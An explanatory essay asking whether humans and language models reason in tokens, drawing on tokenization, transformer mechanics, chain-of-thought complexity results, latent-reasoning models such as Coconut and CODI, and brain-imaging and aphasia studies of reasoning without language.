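# Whether humans and language models reason in tokens, and what mechanistic interpretability can show

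## What tokens are, and three meanings of token-based reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the beginning of a document or conversation, it calculates the probability of each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or some other symbol, and every model has a fixed list of them. Models now solve many problems that people solve by reasoning, so researchers ask what form the reasoning takes in people and in models. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies this question in models. It examines the inside of a trained network and tries to work out which procedure the network carries out.

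A common answer is that models work on tokens and people work on concepts. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for building a model at Meta that predicts whole sentences. It says that existing systems process input and generate output token by token, whereas people operate at several levels of abstraction, "well beyond single words". *Beyond Tokens* starts from the same contrast and proposes training models to predict the concept MOTHER instead of the particular word "mom", "mommy" or "mother". Alberto gives a blunter, popular version in *Inside the AI Industry's Most Expensive Mistake*, a 2026 newsletter essay, objecting to an architecture that forces models to "think" in tokens and reporting that he rarely thinks in words.

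These are different claims. Barrault and colleagues compare what enters and leaves a model with what happens in a person between hearing and speaking. But people also take in and produce words, and a model also does a great deal between input and output. Alberto's complaint is about the steps that recent models write out before they answer, and the essay grants that models can process information without writing it out. To separate these claims, we need to know what a token is and what a model does with it.

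### How text becomes tokens

Before a model processes any text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. OpenAI's guide to its own tokenizer, *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, uses the example "tiktoken is great!". With a recent token list, the sentence becomes six tokens, "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!", and the model receives the numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. An earlier version of the guide used an older list, which cuts "tiktoken" into "t", "ik" and "token". OpenAI also warns that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may all have different numbers. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

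Most tokenizers build their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes as the de facto standard. The method starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, adds that pair to the list as a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc, in which the most common pair is ab. Replacing ab with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the alphabet has grown from three to five. Applied to a large body of text, the method turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a list of tens of thousands of tokens, in which the most common words have their own entries.

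Because words are split according to frequency, the pieces need not be meaningful. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Baptista and colleagues add that two synonyms may take different numbers of tokens if one of them is rare. Some models don't use words or parts of words as tokens but single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and many models also convert images and sound into tokens. "Token-based" is therefore a looser description than "word-based", and a token is a poor candidate for a unit of thought in either humans or language models.

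Philosophers use "token" in another sense, which goes back to C. S. Peirce. Liebesman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Types and Tokens*, explains it with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. In that vocabulary, an entry on a model's token list is a type, and each occurrence of it in a text is a token of that type. The two senses are easy to confuse. The commentator Stephen Downes took Meta's contrast between tokens and concepts for a version of the philosophers' distinction, with concepts in the place of types, although he thought the paper went on to do something else. But a concept is not a word type, since a person who knows no English can have the concept of homework without knowing the English word or its spelling.

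### One forward pass

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model must assign a probability to every possible next token, and "Austin" should get a high one. The model computes these probabilities in one run through all its layers, called a forward pass. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, and the steps below are common to all transformers.

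The run begins with embedding. For each token number, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. This vector is the initial value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The residual stream is a running total, kept as one vector at each text position. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. What a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The numbers in it at a given layer and position are the model's activations.

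Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. This can carry information about "Dallas" and "capital" to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport, and may lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

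A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It passes the vector through a large set of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, and again adds the result. If t stands for the input tokens, E for the embedding table, h for an attention head and m for a feed-forward layer, the first round is, leaving out some rescaling:

x₀ = E t

x₁ = x₀ + the sum of h(x₀) over all heads

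x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of these layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token on the list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers between the embedding and the unembedding. No information can move between positions, so the model can only predict the next token from the present one. The best it can learn is a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything else a language model can do depends on the layers.

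The forward pass ends with probabilities, and a simple sampling routine then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the longer text is the input to the next pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model together with the sampling, and ⊕ means "append". In practice, models store some activations from earlier positions in a cache to save time. Levy and colleagues point out that this changes nothing of substance, since the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

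### Chain of thought

The loop lets a model write text before its answer and then use that text as input. This text is called a chain of thought. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first write that Dallas is in Texas, and every later pass then has "Texas" in its input. Users can get a model to do this by giving it worked examples or telling it to think step by step. A reasoning model is a model that developers have further trained to write a chain of thought by default, often in a part of the output that the user does not see.

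A model generates reasoning tokens by the same mechanism as answer tokens. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference between them to training, since the answer has to make sense to a reader, while the reasoning tokens only have to help produce a good answer, especially where training rewards only the final result. The researchers compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board in each interval. This person would write down intermediate results, do some work mentally without recording it, and perhaps use private abbreviations that an observer would misread. The comparison is particularly good at showing that the board can make a long calculation possible for someone who can do only a little at a time, even if it doesn't record the whole calculation.

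### Three questions in place of one

"Do models reason in tokens?" runs together at least three questions, and each has a counterpart for people.

| Question | For a language model | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | Does it take in and give out tokens? | Speech, with reading and writing |
| Between-steps | Must it put an intermediate result into tokens before a later step can use it? | Inner speech, the experience of talking to oneself silently |
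| Internal-format | Are the concepts it uses within a step discrete, word-like units, or something else? | Mental symbols |

Kean et al. (2026) summarise the two positions in an old dispute about the internal format of human reasoning. Some hold that logical reasoning depends on natural language, and others that it uses a separate "language of thought", a system of mental symbols with its own grammar.

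An answer to one question does not settle the others. Keller and Eisenmann report an experiment in which Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt like the Dallas one. The researchers found two steps inside the model, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model took in tokens and gave out a token, so it is token-based on the input-output question. On the between-steps question it was not, in this instance, because it used the intermediate result without writing it. The internal-format question remains open, because what the researchers labelled "Texas" was a pattern of activity across many neurons, which may or may not behave like a word in a sentence.

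The between-steps question also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole forward pass, a model with a chain of thought does rely on tokens to carry its results forward, and Levy and colleagues call them the sole carrier. If a step is a single layer, a vector called the residual stream carries the results instead. Alberto's complaint is therefore true only if a step is a whole forward pass. Even then, it doesn't apply to Coconut, an experimental system from Meta that Alberto favours, which takes a question and gives an answer in tokens but passes intermediate results between forward passes as vectors.

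People can also be word-based in one sense but not another. If someone speaks fluently but has hardly any words in mind while working on a problem, as Alberto reports, they are word-based only in the input-output sense. Someone who silently repeats a telephone number until they can write it down uses words between steps without saying anything. A system can also use symbols internally without taking in or producing words. Soar, a computer model of human cognition from the 1980s, stores and manipulates explicit symbols, but these stand for objects and relations and need not belong to any spoken language. Language models are almost the reverse by design, since they take in and produce symbols but compute with vectors in between, though training could still have produced something symbol-like within the vectors.

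### Known architecture, unknown execution

The internal-format question is hard to answer for a language model, even though its developers can inspect every number in it. A distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982 explains why. Marr separated three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses and the form in which it represents things, and the implementation level concerns the physical machinery.

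*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes Marr's example of a cash register. The register solves the problem of addition, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. It could add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or convert everything to binary first. Either procedure could be carried out by gears or a chip. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes this last point with algorithms that could run as Python code on a laptop or be carried out by a person sorting index cards.

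Keller and Eisenmann observe that much about language models is known from the start. The chips consist of logic gates that follow simple rules, and the software specifies every matrix multiplication. Developers also choose the training objective, which for the main part of training is to predict the next token. Knowing the objective can help predict behaviour. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that 30 is more common in ordinary text, so a system built to predict text favours it. This result is evidence about the pressures that shaped the model, but it doesn't show how the model counts.

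We don't know the procedure, because nobody wrote it. Training adjusted billions of weights automatically until the predictions were good, and whatever method the weights now carry out is a by-product. The architecture is known but the execution is not, in the sense that we can list all the weights and operations without knowing what they accomplish together. Elhage and colleagues compare working out the procedure to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which is a long string of machine instructions.

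Written steps do not show which computation produced them either. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that writes these numbers one at a time and reads its own output back could get 42 by pairing the earlier numbers from opposite ends, multiplying each pair and adding the products (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1). It could also use a shortcut that uses only the last of them (14×18/6). The written numbers would be the same with either method. A third program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Its output would look like nonsense, but the program would work just as well.

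Marr's levels fit neural networks a little awkwardly. Ku and colleagues place circuits, groups of connected neurons that perform some function, at the implementation level, alongside the brain's neurons. Keller and Eisenmann place the study of circuits at the algorithmic level and single neurons at the implementation level. The dispute arises because a model's "hardware" could mean either the physical chip or the simulated network that runs on it. Keller and Eisenmann's placement is more useful here because a circuit is of interest for the procedure it carries out, which would be the same on any chip.

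The distinction between levels also explains why good performance on symbolic tasks doesn't show whether a model's internal format is symbolic. A model that writes grammatical English and correct algebra behaves as a system of symbols and rules would. But *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic description can be right about the problem a system solves even if the procedure inside is not symbolic. It also notes that developers train these models to imitate symbolic systems such as language, code and mathematics.

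Researchers can still work out the procedure in some small models. In the transformer with no middle layers, multiplying two matrices gives a table that contains the whole procedure. Elhage and colleagues also recovered recognisable procedures from models with one and two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They said they had made much less progress with feed-forward layers, which every full-sized model contains.

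## What the transformer's design settles and what it leaves open

Researchers have not recovered the full procedure of any large language model. A transformer's design leaves open which procedure training will produce, so training a model to predict the next token does not mean that predicting tokens is all that happens inside it, though many people infer this. The design does settle how many steps a model can take in sequence before it has to output a token.

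### The training objective and the learned procedure

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. Alexander also draws a closer parallel with learning. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections to predict better. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still adding. Similarly, training by prediction can produce a model that adds, because adding is a good way to predict the next token in a sum.

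This refutation succeeds because quite different procedures can score equally well on the same objective. It doesn't depend on predictive coding being true, since the comparison with evolution is enough. However, Alexander also suggests that people and models both do "good, normal thinking" on top of strange low-level machinery. The comparison with evolution can't establish this, because selection has also produced reflexes that involve no thinking. To support this stronger claim, Alexander would need to show what particular procedures inside models do, but the essay describes only one, a mechanism that Anthropic researchers found for predicting line breaks. The objective can also affect behaviour, as when GPT-4 counted far more accurately if the answer was a common number.

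Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend the opposing view for abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to its likely cause. In their example riddle, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. A good model answers that Bob may have slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, then calls slipping plausible given the spill. On their account, the model is producing a probable continuation in the style of the many human explanations it has absorbed, without weighing any explanations itself. They say it predicts the word "fire" in a sentence about smoke, without inferring, as a person who sees smoke would, that there is a fire.

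Their evidence is mostly about behaviour. Models invent sources, and they sometimes solve a puzzle in one wording but fail in another, which suggests that they learned a template. When a model beats people at a test, Floridi and colleagues think it may have seen many similar examples in training. They also grant that models pick up causal knowledge from text and can recombine what they know in new ways, which amounts to a kind of statistical inference.

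Much of the argument rests on calling the core of a model "stochastic", meaning that it involves chance. But the forward pass is a fixed calculation, and chance disappears if the sampling routine always picks the most probable token. Floridi and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the process is still stochastic in effect, because training starts from random weights and extracts frequencies and correlations. That describes where the weights came from, so the reply again infers the model's procedure from its training. The same 99% probability for "Austin" could come from a memorised phrase or from working out that Dallas is in Texas.

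To show that models only appear to infer, Floridi and colleagues would need evidence that the intermediate steps of an inference are missing inside the model, or that models succeed only close to their training examples. The second claim has become hard to defend since they wrote about the models of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question, open since the 1970s, about how hard polynomials are to compute. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the year's most important result in the field so far. No training text can have contained the answer. A proof checker supplies the verification that Floridi and colleagues say models lack, but it doesn't find the proof. Such successes still don't show which procedure produced them or what format it used.

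### Serial steps and written tokens

Some calculations have to run in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Within a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If we count an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as one, a model with 60 layers can take at most 60 such steps in a row before it produces a token. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but making it wider doesn't increase the number of steps the model can take in a row.

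Writing a token allows a longer chain of sequential steps. The token becomes an input to the first layer of the next pass, so in a 60-layer model, the next 60 layers can start from a result that took the previous 60 to reach. With 100 written tokens, the longest possible chain is 100 × 60 = 6,000 steps, plus another 60 for the pass that produces the answer. These figures are upper limits, because a model may need only a few of its layers for a given token, and one token can carry forward only a little of what the pass computed.

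A model stores vectors from earlier positions, and its attention heads read them at each new position, so a result that the model worked out at the word "Dallas" can reach later positions without appearing in the text. But this information can only move up through the layers. Layer 20 at a new position can read what layer 19 computed at an earlier position, but not what layer 60 computed there. Only the written token takes a result from the last layer back to the first. Extra positions by themselves don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps, but they give a model more room for parallel work, which is one reason why even meaningless filler tokens can sometimes help.

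Levy and colleagues' State over Tokens account, in which the text is all that a model keeps between passes, fits this design. But the text determines the stored vectors without expressing everything in them, so a model can pass an unwritten result from one position to another as long as it has enough layers left to use it. It needs a token to carry a result between steps only when it runs out of layers.

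Levy and colleagues also distinguish a state from a log. A log records what a process has done, whereas a state only has to contain the information required for the next step. They imagine a program that calculates two Catalan numbers in each round but writes down only the second, recomputing the missing numbers when necessary. It reaches 42 in three rounds instead of six. Someone who read the output as a record of the calculation would miss half of the steps.

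### What written tokens add to a transformer's power

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned the intuition about serial steps into theorems. They take a transformer of fixed size and ask which problems it can solve, for inputs of every length n, if it may write t(n) tokens before it answers. Their central result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

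Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within a given number of steps and a given amount of memory, respectively, ignoring constant factors. The left half means that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of any algorithm. The right half means that a conventional computer can imitate the transformer with little more memory than it takes to hold the written tokens. The computer can recompute everything else, which agrees with Levy and colleagues' account.

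Merrill and Sabharwal use several standard classes of problems to state their results for different lengths of reasoning. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on and a fixed number of layers, however long the input. NC¹ lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length. L contains the problems that need only logarithmic memory, and NL contains those that need only this much memory on a machine that may guess and succeeds if at least one guess works. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficiently solvable.

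| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve | What this means for particular problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot simulate every finite automaton, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| About log n | Only problems in L | Cannot decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links, unless L = NL |
| About n | At least everything a finite automaton can solve | Can follow any process with a fixed number of states |
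| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Can work out what follows from a set of simple if-then rules |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a long list of swaps and asks for the final order. An automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order, can keep track. A transformer can too if it writes down the current order after each swap, because each pass then only has to apply one swap. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed transformer can give the right answer for lists of every length without writing anything before its answer.

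Because the theorem concerns sequences "of every length", it doesn't rule out a large model that tracks the cups silently in every case anyone is likely to try. A model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 swaps would take only ten rounds. If each round took three layers, 60 layers would be enough for about a million swaps. Written steps matter more for problems that seem to have no such shortcut, such as deriving the consequences of if-then rules, where a rule may become usable only after a long series of others has been applied.

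The proof that written tokens can imitate any algorithm works by construction. Each token records one step of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. To find out which symbol is now at some place on the tape, an attention head has to look up the last step at which the machine wrote there. Heads compute averages, so a count of 3 comes out as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20, and a direct comparison would miss the match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a function that they call the layer-norm hash:

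φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) divided by its length

For positive numbers, the result depends only on the ratio of x to y. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) therefore give the same vector, and the head can find the right step by checking whether two vectors are identical.

This construction needs an idealised transformer in which each attention head spreads its attention evenly over some positions and ignores the rest, and no position attends to itself. Layers must also be able to normalise a selected part of their input, which is slightly more than standard models can do. The upper limits hold without these assumptions, but all the results let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal also choose the weights themselves, so the theorems show what some transformer could do, not what training would find. They know of no concrete problem for which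 a logarithmic number of tokens helps, and they say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

The negative results also depend on conjectures. Earlier work had proved that a transformer without written tokens stays inside TC⁰, but nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or L smaller than NL. AI systems settled many old problems in this area in autumn 2026, but these conjectures appear to remain open. One of OpenAI's October results, which Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), is that random choices add no power to computations with logarithmic memory. This is separate from the L versus NL question, which is whether guesses add power. Fortnow also writes in Computational Complexity that the proof of VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

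Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. The most famous is whether P equals NP. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. A week later, in December, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he saw no good approach to the problem and did not expect to live to see a proof. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹, since both lie inside P.

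The new results do affect one of Merrill and Sabharwal's smaller claims. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with about n written tokens cannot recognise every context-free language unless some algorithm can do so in roughly n² steps. Context-free languages include nested brackets and most programming languages. The fastest known algorithms for recognising them take about as long as multiplying two matrices. According to Aaronson, OpenAI has proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This makes recognition possible in about n^2.25 steps, which is fewer than before but still more than n², so the claim stands.

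### How much a token can carry

A written token extends the chain of steps but holds little information. If the token list has 100,000 entries, choosing one conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. Some researchers therefore want models to feed vectors back to themselves instead of words, an idea nicknamed "neuralese". According to *What is neuralese?*, they hope models would become much more efficient and capable if this feedback could carry as much information as the layers pass to one another.

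The comparison overstates what a token loses, because a model can't use all the bits it takes to store a vector. The text determines the vector, so a text of ten tokens can produce at most 100,000¹⁰ different vectors at a given place in the network, which is about 166 bits of information. Filling all 65,536 bits would take a text of at least almost 4,000 tokens. Most of those bits would still be useless, because tiny differences between the numbers barely affect the output, and a later layer can use a difference only if its weights respond to it. Tokens also carry less than their maximum, because many are predictable, like "Obama" after "Barack". But a model can write a lot of them, and 100 tokens can carry up to about 1,660 bits.

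If the text determines everything a vector holds, the vector's advantage must be that it can pass on finished work. The model could feed a result that took all 60 layers to compute straight into the first layer of the next pass, without first reducing it to one word. How much that would help depends on how well words already carry such results. Levy and colleagues leave this open, but they suggest that training on ordinary text may push models to store results in words with their usual meanings, since a private code would go against most of what the models learned.

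### Models that pass vectors in place of words

*What is neuralese?* reported that no publicly available model was known to work this way and that nobody had really demonstrated the theoretical benefits. The evidence comes from research prototypes, which differ in what they replace.

Meta's Large Concept Model works with sentences instead of tokens. A separately trained encoder converts each sentence into a vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector into words. Barrault and colleagues scaled this design to seven billion weights and reported that it generalised to many languages without training on them, outperforming language models of the same size. Much of this generalisation probably comes from the encoder, which gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The model has no tokens between its steps, but each step still corresponds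 to a sentence that the decoder could write out.

Recurrent-depth models fit more sequential steps into a single pass by running some layers repeatedly. Geiping and colleagues built one in 2025 with eight distinct layers. Running the middle four 32 times gives 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, and more repetitions improved the model's scores on reasoning tests. The team also found that its activations trace distinct geometric patterns as the layers repeat. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) cites a later study in which Lu and colleagues translated the same model's activations into tokens. They found evidence that the model neither works through hidden steps like those of a written chain of thought nor gradually refines one answer. But the translations became less meaningful as the depth grew, so the method may have missed something.

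Coconut and CODI keep the standard transformer but use the vector from its last layer as the next input. CODI first sends the vector through a small additional network. Both repeat this latent step a fixed number of times and then answer in ordinary text. Both also learn from written reasoning. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, then trains it to replace them one at a time with latent steps until no written steps remain. CODI trains a writing model and a latent model together, and pushes the latent model's activations at one key token to match the writing model's.

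Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested both methods on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, with six latent steps per question. The latent steps raise the longest possible chain from 12 layers to about 84. One set of questions was school arithmetic. The other two, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, give a list of statements about which categories belong to which others and ask where something belongs. ProsQA has more misleading paths. The researchers also trained a model to write its steps and another to answer at once, with these results:

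| Model | Arithmetic | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 16.8% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| Writes its steps | 41.6% | 99.3% | 74.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 95.1% | 81.6% |

CODI matched the model that writes out its reasoning at arithmetic, using about 12 tokens per question, including latent ones, instead of 31. Coconut did worse than the writing model at arithmetic but far better on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues, who designed Coconut, had concluded that it searches many paths at once by keeping several possibilities in one vector, whereas a written step would have to name a single possibility. Theoretical work shows that such a search is possible and would find routes through a network much more efficiently than written reasoning.

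To test this explanation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent phase early and checked whether the answer changed. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut and CODI generally gave the same answer with no latent steps. The model that writes out its steps still needed 46% of them on PrOntoQA and 92% on ProsQA. Coconut's high score on ProsQA therefore doesn't require a search across latent steps. Its lead over the model that answers immediately may come from its training, which included worked solutions, though the questions may also be too easy to need latent steps. On arithmetic, the latent steps mattered, and the models' answers typically stopped changing after half to two-thirds of them.

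For the arithmetic questions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also translated each latent vector into its ten most probable tokens. On a question about how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, Coconut's vectors yielded 30, then 40, then 70, the intermediate results and the answer. Counting numbers already in the question, the researchers found a complete valid solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's. When they searched instead for solutions to five unrelated problems, they found at least one only 7% and 2% of the time. They found a valid solution for 36% and 24% of wrong answers. The rates for correct answers fell on longer problems, to 38% and 20% at five steps, although only 13 and 20 problems were that long.

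These models could pass on anything a vector can hold, but on arithmetic they mostly passed on the numbers a person would have written down. When the researchers translated a vector into tokens, ten tokens typically accounted for at least 90% of the probability. This may be because both systems were trained to imitate written steps. The translation can also detect only what corresponds to single tokens. A larger model that developed latent steps without written examples might use them quite differently.

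## Whether people reason in words: evidence from brains and behaviour

A person who does sums silently may or may not put the intermediate results into words. Neuroscientists have tested whether people reason in words in two main ways. They scan healthy people to see whether the brain's language areas are active during reasoning, and they test whether people who have lost most of their language can still reason.

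### The language network during reasoning

Much of the scanning work comes from Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and colleagues. They study the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when a person understands or produces language. Its position differs between people, so averaging many brains can make two neighbouring areas look like one. The researchers therefore locate the network separately in each participant. The participant reads ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words such as "bizby" in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of nerve activity. The areas that respond more to the sentences count as that person's language network.

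Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, measured activity in these areas during arithmetic, working memory tasks, music, and tasks in which people have to override a habit, and found little or no response. Fedorenko's later article *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* mentions one exception, an area in the left middle frontal gyrus.

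Computer code is a harder test, because it has word-like symbols and nested structure, as sentences do. For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned 24 adults who knew Python, a text-based programming language, and 19 who knew ScratchJr, in which programs consist of pictures. Participants worked out what a program would do, or solved the same problem described in English. The language network responded much less to the code than to the English. It still responded more strongly to Python than to made-up words, but this wasn't true of ScratchJr. Python programs with Japanese variable names produced the same response in people who knew no Japanese, so English variable names weren't the reason for the response to Python.

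The strongest response to code came from the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas in both hemispheres that are active in many kinds of difficult tasks. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. They also found that understanding code relied on frontal and parietal areas, though mainly on the left, and shared these areas with formal logic.

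Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested logic with three tasks. In the first, 17 people saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to guess the rule. For example, if [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] becomes [8, 6, 8], then [8, 4, 2] should become [2, 4, 8, 4, 2]. In the second, 23 people judged deductions from statements such as "if the block is large, it isn't yellow". The easy deductions inferred that a large block isn't yellow, and the hard ones that a yellow block isn't large. In the third, 17 people looked for the odd one out among four geometric patterns.

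The language network responded no more to hard deductions than to easy ones, and hard patterns produced no significant extra response either. Guessing a rule produced slightly more activity than applying a known one, but the network's response to sentences was more than four times as large. The deduction result is weaker than it looks because participants had to read every problem, so the network was active throughout, and comparing hard problems with easy ones removes whatever they have in common. If people put every deduction into words, this comparison might not reveal it. Kean and colleagues also accept that fMRI could miss a brief contribution from language.

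### What a lesion can show that a scan cannot

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but the person might have done just as well without it. If someone has lost the area to brain damage and still does the task normally, the area isn't necessary for it.

In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) used both methods on the same drawings. Some drawings showed a likely event, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and others showed the roles reversed. When 21 healthy people judged whether the events were plausible, their language networks responded clearly, although the drawings contained no words. The scans alone don't show whether people need language to understand who is doing what to whom.

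The researchers then tested two men, S.A. and P.R., who had global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to produce and understand language. S.A. judged 91.0% of the drawings correctly and P.R. 84.6%, compared with an average of 95.7% for healthy people of similar age. When deciding whether a sentence matched a drawing, S.A. scored 60.8% and P.R. 46.4%, while the healthy group averaged 98.3% and guessing would give 50%. The language network therefore takes part in judging pictured events, but people can mostly judge them without it. The network may still help, because P.R.'s score on the drawings was three standard deviations below the healthy average.

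Both men had already taken part in a study of arithmetic with S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical training (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005, *Agrammatic but numerate*). All three had large left-hemisphere lesions and severe difficulty with grammar.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
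| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Sums in which brackets matter (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

None of the men could reliably tell sentences like "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", yet they mostly got both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 right. They also coped with brackets. None of them made more than four mistakes of the kind where 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is worked out from left to right, giving 24 instead of 6. They probably weren't calculating in number words either. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46% of the time, although he understood digits perfectly.

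However, the men worked with digits on paper and could write down intermediate results. Digits are symbols, and for a language model they would be tokens. The study therefore shows that people can calculate without words between steps, but not that they can do it without written symbols.

Kean and colleagues gave the number-list task to S.A., by then 78, and to G.S., a 50-year-old man with similarly severe aphasia. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, performing about as well as healthy people. On a test of completing geometric patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages. Neither could attempt the verbal deductions, so the evidence that deduction survives severe aphasia comes from a pattern test that also requires guessing rules.

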